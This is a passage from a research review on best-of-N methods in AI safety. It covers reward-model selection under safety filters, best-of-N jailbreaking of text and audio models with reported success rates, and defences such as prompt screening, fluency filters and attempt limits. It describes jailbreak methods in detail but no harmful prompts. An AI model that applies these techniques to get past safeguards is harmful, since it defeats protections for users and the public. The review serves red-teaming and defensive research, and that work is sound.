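The difference between Beaver and Skywork probably comes from their training data. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes how Dai, Pan and colleagues trained Beaver. They asked people to rank pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, then trained the reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model on the harmlessness rankings. In their example, a detailed answer to a question about becoming a murderer counts as more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful.

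*BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a preference dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, reports no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and the safety label. There can still be a strong pattern among the highest scores when the overall correlation is weak. In the Qwen experiment, accepted responses that were unsafe were more likely than safe ones to get very high Beaver scores. With Skywork, the safe responses extended further into the highest scores.

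Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* on 26 million preference pairs from a wide range of public sources, without separating helpfulness from harmlessness. The model used in the Qwen experiment chose the preferred response in 82.8% of pairs on a harmlessness test designed for best-of-N. This fits its better results, but the experiment can't isolate the cause because the two reward models also differ in their underlying language models and amount of training data.

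Constrained best-of-N can separate harmlessness from helpfulness by using a filter to enforce safety and a reward model to rank the remaining responses. But a reward model trained only on helpfulness can't correct the filter's mistakes. One also trained on harmlessness provides a second check, but it may favour refusals even when the question is harmless.

Safety benchmarks may not be a reliable way to choose a reward model. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 96.9% on the safety part of a general benchmark, RewardBench 2, almost the same as the newer model's 96.7%. On the harmlessness test designed for best-of-N, it scored 59.9%, 23 points below the newer model. A better check is to label responses to realistic prompts that the filter accepts, then compare the highest reward scores among the safe and unsafe ones. This takes a lot of labelling if N is large, because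 the responses that matter are rare.

### When the label is wrong

Treating a classifier's labels as the truth adds uncertainty to all of these rates. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), 48 of 1,040 responses from two Llama models were successful attacks according to human labels. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of them and wrongly flagged 6 other responses, while Llama Guard 3 missed 3 and wrongly flagged 20. The Qwen experiment counted a response as safety hacking if Llama Guard accepted it and the HarmBench classifier flagged it. If the same definition were applied to these 1,040 responses, at most 3 of the cases counted could be real, and up to 6 could be mistakes by the HarmBench classifier.

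Those responses came from different models and attacks, and Llama Guard's acceptance threshold in the Qwen experiment was strict, so the proportions may not carry over. Still, the HarmBench classifier agreed with human annotators only 78.3% of the time in *JailbreakBench*. Using the same labels for Beaver and Skywork reduces the effect of labelling errors but doesn't remove it. If the classifier wrongly flags long, harmless answers about dangerous subjects and Beaver scores such answers highly, part of the difference between the reward models would come from those errors. The responses they scored also all came from a single 7-billion-parameter model, and a model that writes unsafe responses less often could give different rates.

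### Limiting how far selection can move

An operator who can't tell whether a reward model behaves like Beaver or like Skywork can limit how much the ranking matters. Let π_acc be the distribution of a randomly chosen accepted response, and let π be the distribution of the response that the operator returns. The coverage measure from Huang and colleagues becomes

C = E_π[ π(y) / π_acc(y) ].

It equals 1 if the operator picks an accepted response at random and grows as selection concentrates on fewer responses. Wachi and colleagues prove that

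|P(safety hacking) − κ| ≤ √( (C − 1)·κ·(1 − κ) ).

The left side is the size of a covariance between how much selection changes a response's weight and whether the response is unsafe. The right side is the product of the two standard deviations, which a covariance can't exceed. With κ = 2.5% and C = 1.5, for example, the rate of safety hacking can't exceed 13.5%. N doesn't appear in the formula, so the bound holds for any number of candidates as long as C stays fixed.

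Constrained pessimistic sampling keeps C small by adapting a method that Huang and colleagues designed for ordinary best-of-N. It first clips reward scores to a fixed range, then multiplies the probability of each accepted response by

w(y) = max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

with λ chosen so that the average weight among accepted responses is 1. Suppose four accepted candidates score 1, 2, 3 and 4. With β = 1, their chances of selection are 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. With β = 4 the chances are closer together, at 16%, 22%, 28% and 34%, and with β = 0.2 the top candidate always wins. The weights rise linearly with reward, while those of the tilted distribution rise exponentially, so one extreme score has less effect.

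If the clipped scores span a range R, no response becomes more than 1 + R/β times as likely as under random selection from the accepted set. The rate of safety hacking therefore can't exceed κ·(1 + R/β). In the simulation, κ is 2.5%, R is 4 and β is 1, so this limit is 12.5%, much tighter than the covariance bound of 34%. The actual rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% for every N up to 8,192. With weaker control, the rate rose to 4.2% at β = 0.1 and 15.2% at β = 0.02.

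With Skywork and the real responses, however, pessimistic sampling did worse than plain selection at N = 256, with a rate of 8.7% against 6.8%. The absolute value in the theorem helps explain this. Coverage control limits how far the rate can move from κ in either direction, so it also reduces the benefit when the ranking favours safe responses. It protects against a bad ranking, but an operator with good evidence that safe responses score highest would do better with plain selection, at least for N close to the values tested.

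Neither method can remove contamination, which depends on the filter. If q is the share of responses that the filter accepts, then

κ ≤ (mean squared error of the filter) / (b²·q).

Making the threshold b stricter, from 0.8 to 0.95, lowers the factor 1/b² only from 1.56 to 1.11. The same change raises the factor 1/(1 − b) from 5 to 20 in a second bound, on the reward lost when the filter rejects good responses. Both bounds are worst-case limits and the real effects could be smaller, but the bounds suggest that improving the filter's accuracy is safer than making the threshold stricter.

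Another option is to keep using the safety score after the filter has accepted a response. A hard filter treats scores of 0.96 and 0.999 alike. Under the cost penalty of Chittepu and colleagues, a response with a lower safety score would need a higher reward to be selected. But an unsafe response that the cost model rates as harmless would receive almost no penalty, and without a filter, a high enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. Combining a filter with a penalty would avoid the second problem, though Wachi and colleagues did not test this combination.

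Their bounds for constrained best-of-N also require independent candidates, so they don't cover methods such as Saffron-1 and InferenceGuard, which use scores during generation to decide what to write next. Wachi and colleagues suggest that such methods could amplify filter errors more, because they repeatedly steer the text towards high scores. This is plausible, but Wachi and colleagues did not measure it.

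## Best-of-N as an attack

In constrained best-of-N, the operator's search can find an unsafe response that the filter missed. An attacker runs a similar search from outside, and needs only to send prompts and read the responses. Here, N is the number of attempts the attacker makes at one harmful request.

### Ten thousand attempts at each request

In December 2024, Hughes and colleagues tried this attack on the leading models of the time. They tried each of 159 HarmBench requests up to 10,000 times, with a new random alteration of the text each time. The requests stayed readable, and no attempt depended on the result of an earlier one.

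A single plain request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6% of the time (1 request in 159). The success rate rose to 41% within 100 altered attempts and 78% within 10,000. For GPT-4o, the rates were 50% and 89%. The attack also succeeded on 52% of requests to a version of Llama 3 8B protected by circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Hughes and colleagues added OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to the list of vulnerable systems in the version of their paper published at NeurIPS 2025.

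They counted a response as a success if it gave any information relevant to the harmful request, even if the information was incomplete. They report that most successes were comprehensive, but a stricter standard would lower the success rates.

### Why varying the prompt helps

Resending a request unchanged worked much less well than altering it. Within 500 attempts on Gemini 1.5 Pro, altered prompts succeeded on 24% of requests, 3.5 times as many as plain resends. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the paper reports 56% and 68%, or 22 and 3.5 times the rates for plain resends. It may have swapped the figures for these two models, since GPT-4o was easier to break than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at both 100 and 10,000 attempts, but altered prompts have a large advantage either way.

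When Hughes and colleagues again sent prompts that had worked once, the prompts produced harmful responses only about 20% of the time across text, images and audio, and about 30% of the time for text alone. The researchers found no clear pattern in which alterations worked, and concluded that the attack succeeds because it adds variance to the input rather than because particular alterations have special properties.

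The 30% figure also shows that some altered prompts are much better than others. Let p be the chance that a particular altered prompt works. The search is more likely to find prompts with a high p, so the average rate at which successful prompts work again is

E[p²] / E[p].

If every altered prompt had a 1% chance of working, a prompt that worked once would work again only 1% of the time. If instead 1 altered prompt in 30 worked 30% of the time and the rest never worked, the average chance would still be 1%, but a prompt that worked once would work again 30% of the time.

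In this second case, an attacker who sends a new altered prompt each time has a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts. An attacker who picks one altered prompt at random and resends it 100 times succeeds only about 3% of the time, because most altered prompts never work. With new prompts, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − E[p])^N, so only the average p matters. Alterations therefore help when the plain request has almost no chance of success but some altered forms of it can succeed.

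This also explains why the attack worked when the target's temperature was 0. The success rate on text fell by 0.7% for Claude 3 Opus, though it fell by 27.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Changes to the prompt supplied most of the variation the attack needed on some models, but random sampling also contributed a lot on others.

### How newer models fare

Most of the models that Hughes and colleagues attacked are now at least two years old. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three recent Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Five judge models from different companies reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted only those that at least four judges rated harmful.

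| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search, which revises the prompt after each refusal | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, per attempt | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

Fixed disguises are the closest of these to the random alterations of 2024, and the low rates are encouraging. But Franco tried only six disguises per request, so the test can't show what thousands of random alterations would do. The 80 successes against Opus 4.8 came from at most 1% of the requests. If every attempt on every request had a 0.17% chance of success, 1,000 attempts per request would succeed on 82% of requests. The true figure would probably be much lower because requests differ so much.

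Adaptive search usually succeeded within one or two revisions, and further revisions added little. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in this test mostly because it gave no response more often. Among prompts that got a response, the attack success rates were 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the least robust overall, although Franco used a different attacking model against it.

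*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a search for universal jailbreaks, meaning ones that work on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. Neither random search nor expert guidance found any for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both methods found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and expert guidance found about ten times as many as random search. This is compatible with Franco's results, because a model can resist every universal jailbreak and still give a harmful answer to 5% of individual requests.

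Other published figures on repeated attempts concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else. The figures for Opus 4.5 below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for the later models from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column shows what the simple formula would predict if every test case had the same chance of success.

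| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

Opus 5 is a clear improvement on Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol had an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts on the same benchmark. The Opus 4.5 figures come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan and may not be comparable with the later ones, but repeated attempts raised the success rate considerably for all three Opus models, though by less than the formula predicts. The gap between the predicted and observed rates is large at 100 attempts, which suggests that attacks on some of the test cases almost never succeed.

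Not all developers publish such figures. According to VentureBeat, the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 didn't show how attack success rates change over repeated attempts. None of the newer tests described here repeats the 10,000 random alterations, so they don't show how well that attack would work on current models.

### Prompt search as alignment to an unsafe reward

Random alterations ignore any information about which prompts are promising. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, the published version of *LIAR*, describe the search for better prompts with the same mathematics that developers use for alignment. Let x be a harmful request, q some text added to it, and ρ₀ a language model's original distribution over such additions. The attacker wants a distribution ρ that maximises

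E_ρ[R_unsafe(x, q)] − β·KL(ρ ‖ ρ₀).

Here R_unsafe is the unsafe reward for an addition, and the KL penalty keeps the additions close to ordinary text. As in safety training, the solution is a tilted distribution. Sampling from it directly takes too much computation, so Beetham and colleagues approximate it with best-of-N.

They compare best-of-N with the optimal distribution ρ* and bound the shortfall in reward:

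shortfall ≤ KL(ρ* ‖ ρ₀) / (N − 1).

This can't hold for raw rewards on any scale, because doubling all the rewards would double the shortfall without changing the right-hand side. It does hold if the reward is log F(q), where F(q) is the share of additions from ρ₀ that score no higher than q. When ties are negligible, best-of-N multiplies each addition's probability by

N·F(q)^(N−1) = N·exp( (N−1)·log F(q) ).

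That is the tilted distribution for the reward log F with β = 1/(N−1). Best-of-N therefore maximises average log F minus β times the KL divergence. The bound follows because another distribution's average log F can exceed that of best-of-N by at most 1/(N−1) times its additional KL divergence.

For example, picking at random from the top 1% of additions gives a distribution with a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. With N = 100, best-of-N falls short of this distribution by at most 0.047 in average log F. But this bound only concerns ranking, so if none of the additions gets past the target's safety training, the highly ranked one that best-of-N finds will fail too.

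Beetham and colleagues found large differences between targets on 104 test requests.

| Target | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.55% | 53.08% | 97.12% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.25% | 73.94% | 96.15% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65% | 2.31% | 3.85% |

The 3.85% for Llama-2-7B corresponds to four of the 104 requests. If every request had the same 0.65% chance per attempt, 100 attempts at each would have succeeded on about 48% of them. The successes were therefore concentrated on a few requests, and more attempts of the same kind would probably add few successes.

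The attack counted as a success if the start of the target's response contained no phrase from a list of refusals. This is a weak test, because the added text can change the subject, and the target may then answer a harmless question. Beetham and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that it gets worse with longer additions. Part of the difference between Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B could also come from how readily each model refuses harmless questions.

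The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that one type of attack had an average success rate of 96.0% when responses were judged by keyword matching, but 2.7% when they were judged by a language model with a more detailed scoring guide. The 97% for Vicuna-7B could therefore be much too high.

### More attempts or better prompts

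An attacker with a fixed number of attempts can use them all on separate prompts or try fewer prompts and revise each one. Beetham and colleagues tested this trade-off with PAIR, an automated attack in which one language model writes prompts and revises them after seeing the target's responses. They gave PAIR 90 attempts per request against GPT-3.5. It succeeded on 92.7% of requests with 90 separate prompts and no revision, and on 98.8% with 30 starting prompts and up to three rounds each.

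They conclude that most of PAIR's success comes from best-of-N sampling. The success rate per attempt supports this, since it was 6.5% without revision and 7.2% with it. However, revision reduced the share of requests that no attempt broke from 7.3% to 1.2%, so it may matter most for requests that resist ordinary sampling. Those shares match 6 and 1 out of 82 requests, so the difference would be only five requests.

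Variety among the prompts matters too. In another test on Vicuna-7B, Beetham and colleagues made the added text more predictable. The success rate for one attempt rose from 12% to 19%, but the rate within 100 attempts fell from 95% to 85%. The more predictable additions were also more alike, so an attacker was more likely to repeat the same failure.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) examined more generally the trade-off between optimising a prompt and sampling more responses. Many attacks use nearly all their computation to optimise a prompt, then draw a single response from the target. Depending on the attack, one optimisation step took 35 to 392 times as much computation as drawing one more response. Shifting some of that computation to sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points without increasing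 the total.

The table shows results on 100 HarmBench requests after a standard optimisation attack. The columns differ only in the number of responses drawn from the final prompt.

| Target | 1 response | 50 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B with deeper safety training | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 if the attacker draws only one response, but less safe if the attacker draws 50. Qi and colleagues trained the third model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. This training made a single response much safer, but the attack still succeeded on about half of the requests within 50 responses. The attack needs access to the model's internals, which someone using a commercial model's public interface wouldn't have.

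Beyer and colleagues also examined whether optimisation improved the prompts. For most attacks it barely did, and repeated sampling during optimisation may explain much of their success. The most effective attack did improve its prompts, mainly by making refusals rarer. The share of compliant responses that were seriously harmful stayed about the same. This fits the account of shallow safety training.

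Resending the same unoptimised prompt up to 50 times drew harmful responses to 46% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B. Allowing 1,000 attempts raised this only to 65%, while the best optimised prompts reached 84% within 50. Extra attempts are an easy way to find harmful responses that are uncommon but possible. Beyond a certain point, better prompts help more, because the remaining requests have almost no chance of success in their plain form. All of these models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the relative benefit of extra attempts and better prompts could be different for larger ones.

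### Which defences repetition wears down

Whether another attempt helps also depends on how the defence works. A classifier that screens prompts, such as Llama Guard, gives the same result every time for the same prompt, so resending a blocked prompt achieves nothing, but each new wording might be misclassified. A model that assesses the request while writing its answer may refuse on one attempt and comply on another, even if the prompt is the same.

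*Depth, Not Breadth* reports an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B that separates these effects. The researchers disguised each of 100 harmful requests with a published technique, then either sent the same disguised prompt 100 times or varied its wording each time.

| Requests broken within 100 attempts | Same prompt each time | New wording each time |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95 | 99 |
| The model assesses the request while answering | 67 | 74 |
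| A separate classifier screens the prompt | 13 | 57 |

New wording made a large difference against the classifier. Against the self-assessment, the difference between 67 and 74 could be due to chance. In a separate set of tests, setting the temperature to 0 reduced the number of requests broken from 59 to 16 under self-assessment, and from 96 to 83 with no defence. This supports the idea that the model was making a new safety decision on each attempt.

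A high blocking rate per attempt can hide this weakness. On Gemma 2 9B, the self-assessment stopped 99.8% of attempts and the classifier stopped 95.6%. Yet within 100 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 12 requests under self-assessment and 10 under the classifier. The classifier's mistakes were concentrated on fewer requests, so most of the extra successes were repeats on the same requests.

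The researchers recommend a separate screening step with a fixed verdict, but they did not measure how many harmless requests it would block. They also checked how serious the harmful responses were. Of the 67 requests the attack succeeded on under self-assessment with Llama 3.1 8B, only 24 produced specific, usable information. The figure was 8 of 22 for Qwen2.5-7B and 1 of 15 for Gemma 2 9B. Counting every judged success can therefore overstate the practical harm by a factor of about three or more.

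### Screening prompts with a second model

*Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) tested a screening step against the random prompt alterations used by Hughes and colleagues. A second model evaluates each prompt several times, deciding each time whether it is dangerous or looks like an attempted jailbreak. The system blocks the prompt if more than a third of the evaluations flag it. The researchers used five evaluations per prompt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 25 with the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

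| Prompts blocked | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,045 successful jailbreaks from Hughes and colleagues | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 new successful jailbreaks of Llama 3 8B | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 159 plain harmful requests | 100% | 98.7% |
| 250 normal prompts | 0% | 0.4% |

Llama 3 8B blocked nearly all the prompts that had jailbroken it. A model may fail to refuse a request but still recognise it as harmful when asked only to assess it. The altered text may also be a warning sign, since ordinary users rarely write that way.

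Armstrong and colleagues estimate that screening makes this attack about 500 times harder. That would be a major improvement, but a persistent attacker could still succeed sometimes. In the team's tests, 3.4% of altered prompts jailbroke Llama 3 8B, an average of about 170 successes in 5,000 attempts at each request. If those successes were spread evenly across requests and 0.2% of them got past the screen, the attacker would still jailbreak the model on about 29% of requests.

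The errors weren't evenly spread, however. On another set of 1,000 altered prompts, which had failed to jailbreak Llama 3 8B, Claude let through five, all versions of just three requests. One of the five prompts passed all five evaluations. Repeating the check can correct random errors, but it helps little when the model consistently misjudges a request.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. With only 250 normal prompts, the 95% confidence intervals extend to 1.5% for Claude and 2.2% for Llama 3 8B. Even a 0.4% rate would mean that a service receiving a million prompts a day wrongly blocks 4,000 of them. The test doesn't show how often screening blocks legitimate questions about medicine, crime or computer security, which are the most likely to look dangerous.

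Screening responses as well as prompts could catch some of the remaining attacks. On its own, a response check blocked 760 of 1,000 successful jailbreaks, though some of the other 240 responses may have been harmless. It also caught all three of the successful jailbreaks that had got past one of the prompt checks. Both checks add computation and delay to every request, and the prompt check alone needs 5 or 25 extra model calls.

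### Fluency filters and limits on attempts

A fluency filter takes less computation. It blocks prompts with high perplexity, which is typical of randomly altered text. Beetham and colleagues found that Hughes and colleagues' alterations raised the perplexity of prompts enough for such a filter to detect them easily. Beetham and colleagues used a language model to generate their own additions, which had an average perplexity of about 2, so the same filter would miss them. Prompts from one of the older optimisation attacks had an average perplexity of over 80,000.

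Another option is to clean up the text before screening it, for example by removing unusual capitalisation and spacing. If this turned all the altered versions into the same prompt, a classifier that always gives the same result for the same text would give the attacker only one chance to get past it. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, the cleaning step left all 100 versions of each request distinct, so it didn't reduce the number of chances.

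An operator can also limit the number of attempts. A cap of 100 attempts per request would have reduced the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 78% to 41%. A limit helps less when an attacker combines random alterations with another jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues did this and needed only 274 attempts to reach a success rate that had previously taken about 6,000. A limit helps even less against the adaptive search that Franco tested, which usually succeeds within one or two revisions.

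To enforce a cap per request, the operator has to recognise when differently worded prompts are the same request and when several accounts belong to one attacker. A simpler rule is to suspend any account after a few blocked prompts. Suppose the screen blocks 99.8% of an attacker's prompts and the operator suspends an account after three blocks. The attacker then needs about 170 accounts, on average, to get one prompt past the screen, and that prompt still has to get past the model's own safety training.

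Such a strict rule would also affect honest users. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless prompts has about a 76% chance of being blocked at least three times. The operator could count only blocks that occur close together, or have a person review the account first. A patient attacker could spread attempts out so that the blocks don't occur close together, but making thousands of attempts would then take much longer.

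## Audio models

Hughes and colleagues discovered best-of-N jailbreaking while testing models that take speech as input. Speech suits the attack because the same sentence can be recorded in many different ways, and the model can respond differently to each recording.

### How a model processes speech

A digital recording is a series of numbers that trace a sound wave. Software converts it into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. A speech encoder, such as OpenAI's Whisper, turns the spectrogram into vectors (lists of numbers), and an adapter converts those into the kind of vectors the language model uses for written tokens. DiVA, an open model built on Llama 3 8B, works this way. GLM-4-Voice, another open model, replaces every 0.08 seconds of speech with one token from a fixed set, so its language model receives both speech and text as tokens.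 OpenAI hasn't disclosed which approach GPT-4o uses.

Both designs keep information that a transcript leaves out. The speaker's voice, speed and pitch, and any background noise, change the numbers that reach the language model and so change the probabilities of its responses. These properties can vary continuously and in any combination, whereas written text can vary only one character at a time. Liu and Liu (2025), in *Enhancing Speech Large Language Models through Reinforced Behavior Alignment*, point out that a model may transcribe a spoken request correctly and still answer it less safely than a good text model would answer the transcript.

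Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DiVA take speech but reply in text, while GPT-4o Realtime, the system behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in 2024, returns both text and synthesised speech. Hughes and colleagues judged only the text, so their results don't cover harm that comes from how an answer sounds.

### Up to 7,200 recordings of each request

For the audio version of the attack, Hughes and colleagues used human recordings of the same 159 HarmBench requests. They altered the sound at random and sent each model up to 7,200 versions of each request.

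| Model | Form of the answer | Success within 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Text | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Text | 71% |
| GPT-4o Realtime | Text and speech | 71% |
| DiVA | Text | 87% |

All four are 2024 models, so these rates are poor estimates for current voice assistants. Manual review mattered more here than for most of the text models, because the automatic grader was wrong about 11% of the successes it flagged on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 14% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In some of those cases, the model had only transcribed the request.

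Within 500 attempts, altered recordings succeeded on 3 times as many requests as resending the unaltered recordings for GPT-4o, and on 4.75 times as many for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Setting the temperature to 0, which reduces randomness in the response, lowered success more for audio than for text or images. Hughes and colleagues suggest that audio systems filter their input heavily, which would remove some of the variation before it reaches the language model.

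Successful recordings were hard to reuse. When resent, they produced harmful responses only 15% of the time on average, half the rate for written prompts. On Gemini 1.5 Flash the median was about 2%, so for half of the successful recordings an attacker would need, on average, about 50 or more further attempts to get a second harmful response.

Even inaudible differences between recordings affected how often the models responded harmfully. Applying the same alteration to a recording a second time produced a file that sounded identical, although over half of its waveform values had changed slightly. The rate of harmful responses fell from 14.6% to 9.7%. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that the models are highly sensitive to small changes in sound. Some of the drop is probably a selection effect, since the search favours recordings with a high chance of success, but that explanation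 also requires success to depend partly on details a listener can't hear.

### Audio methods that failed

Hughes and colleagues also describe several audio attacks that didn't work. Changing one property of the sound at a time raised success by at most about 5 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the models' training already covers ordinary variations of this kind.

The researchers then looked for a universal alteration, one that would work on many requests. Of 480 random combinations, none succeeded on more than 4% of requests to either Gemini model. Combining the most promising single alterations by hand did little better, succeeding on at most 5% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Flash and 8% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. An automated search that added one alteration at a time improved success on the requests it used, but not on new ones. An evolutionary algorithm, which generates new combinations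 from the more successful earlier ones, showed no upward trend.

The researchers couldn't predict well which attempts would succeed, either. A statistical model that used the alterations and the original recording ranked a successful attempt above a failed one only 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This is a problem for defenders as well as attackers, because successful attempts have no characteristic sound that a filter could block.

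Two other ideas failed. Morse code didn't work because the Gemini models couldn't reliably tell long tones from short ones. The researchers also paired sounds of gunfire or explosions with a written question about the object making the noise. The models' safety training still worked, but the researchers tested this only briefly.

### Is speech a weaker point than text?

In the most direct comparison of speech and text, Hughes and colleagues had a language model write 164 introductions meant to make refusals less likely, then put each one before the same harmful requests in both forms. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, 161 of the 164 worked better in speech, with an average success rate of 33.8% compared with 5.4% in text. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 129 worked better in speech, and the averages were 5.8% in speech and 1.4% in text.

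Two benchmarks cover more models. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models with plain harmful requests and eight kinds of attack. *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with written jailbreaks converted to speech. The number of attempts and the definition of success vary too much for the headline success rates to be comparable.

| | Requests | Attempts per request | What counts as success |
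|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 159, in human voices | Up to 7,200 | Any relevant harmful information, after review by hand |
| Peng and colleagues | 246, mostly in synthetic voices | 1 to 600, depending on the attack | A harm score of at least 4 out of 5 from GPT-4o |
| Song and colleagues | 1,495, in synthetic voices | 1, averaged over five runs | No refusal phrase in the response |

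In JALMBench, plain harmful requests succeeded 21.5% of the time in speech and 17.0% in text. Nearly all of this difference comes from one model, LLaMA-Omni, which gave harmful answers to 58.9% of spoken requests and 9.6% of written ones. The other 11 models averaged about 18% in both forms, although some were more vulnerable in speech and others in text.

Peng and colleagues argue that models which convert speech to tokens apply their text safety training to speech more reliably. GLM-4-Voice fits this claim, with 19.5% in speech and 18.7% in text. But Qwen2-Audio had a similarly small difference, with 7.3% in speech and 6.9% in text, and it uses the same Whisper encoder as LLaMA-Omni. How developers train the model to use speech seems to matter at least as much as the type of encoder.

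Changing the speaker had little effect on average. Across accents, male and female voices, speech synthesisers and human recordings, the mean success rate stayed between 21.5% and 24.5%. Rates for individual models varied much more. A British accent lowered SALMONN's rate from 38.6% to 19.1% but raised Spirit LM's from 27.2% to 39.8%.

Song and colleagues report both forms for four models, and only LLaMA-Omni was weaker in speech.

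| Attack success rate | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.2% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 64.8% | 55.2% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 67.7% | 85.2% |

The written jailbreaks were kept only if they already worked on ChatGPT, which could make defences against text attacks look weaker than they are, especially for GPT-4o. Still, LLaMA-Omni stands out in both benchmarks. The evidence points to weaknesses in particular models rather than in speech input generally.

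Song and colleagues also searched for altered recordings that made each model's response less like a refusal. They don't state how many recordings the search could try. The measured success rate rose on all five models they tested this way, for example from 61.1% to 73.7% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. They conclude that the alterations made the models less safe. However, the share of responses that GPT-4o judged to violate content policy fell on all five models, for example from 35.0% to 24.9% for GPT-4o itself, and the responses became less relevant to the requests. The alterations may have made the speech harder to understand, so that the models stopped refusing without giving more harmful answers. Average harm scores rose slightly on four of the five models, though, so the evidence is mixed.

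Counting refusal phrases can also make a model look safer than it is. By that measure, the attack success rate against SALMONN was only 13.7% on the unaltered recordings, but GPT-4o judged that 57.7% of its responses violated policy.

### What a scorer would need to process

The simplest way to select the safest of several responses from an audio model is to score their transcripts, because existing text reward models and safety filters can do this. Like cleaning up altered text before screening it, transcription may also remove much of the variation that an attacker relies on.

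But a transcript omits anything that isn't words. In the failed attack with gunfire, a scorer given only the written question could not identify the object it refers to. A spoken reply could also use harmless words in a threatening tone or imitate a real person's voice, and the transcript would show neither the tone nor the imitation.

Transcripts also work less well when speech contains hesitations and repetitions. Liu and Liu measured how often a judge preferred each system's answers to those of an unmodified Qwen2-Audio, adjusting for length. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model working from Whisper transcripts scored 77.0% on clear speech but 54.6% on speech with these disfluencies. A smaller model they trained to process speech directly scored 76.2% and 61.7%. These figures measure general answer quality, so they are only indirect evidence about safety scoring.

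A scorer that takes the audio itself could in principle use tone and background sounds, but it is doubtful that current ones do so reliably. *AudioGuard* (2026) reports how accurately different models label audio as safe or unsafe. On speech, GPT-Audio was 85% accurate and Audio Flamingo 3 was 52% accurate. On another test set, however, Audio Flamingo 3 reached 83% and GPT-Audio 61%.

A model that accepts audio may also miss relevant information in it. When Hughes and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini models to describe recordings, the models could detect changes in speed but were poor at identifying emotions, speaker characteristics and everyday noises such as a dog barking. GPT-4o detected background noise but didn't identify it correctly, possibly because its software screens out sounds other than speech. A scorer with the same limitations would miss much of the information that a transcript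 leaves out.

### Rewards for training speech models

Liu and Liu score the responses of speech models with a reward to train the models by reinforcement learning, not to choose an answer for the user. They create four spoken versions of each instruction, varying the speaker, accent, noise and hesitations, and sample four responses to each version. The reward combines a judge's preference, checks on answers that have a known solution, agreement between the responses to different versions, and a bonus for reasoning only when it helps.

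Training Qwen2-Audio this way raised its consistency across spoken versions from 82.6 to 96.2 on a scale of 0 to 100. This could matter for best-of-N jailbreaking, because if a model refused every version of a harmful request equally often, altering the recording would work no better than resending it unchanged. However, a model that complies with every version is as consistent as one that refuses every version, so rewarding consistency makes a model safer only if its usual response is already safe. The experiments cover instruction following, question answering, reasoning and translation, but not jailbreaks. None of the four parts of the reward rates how a spoken answer sounds.

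### Defences for audio models

No published work appears to test best-of-N as a safety defence for audio models. Results for text models and models that take images don't establish how well it would work on speech.

Recent audio defences mostly change the model's internal processing. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a small network that uses the model's middle layers to estimate how likely the input is to be unsafe. Trained additions to the later layers then intervene more strongly when the estimated risk is higher. *SARSteer* (2025) describes steering the model's internal representations towards refusal. Neither method draws several responses and selects one.

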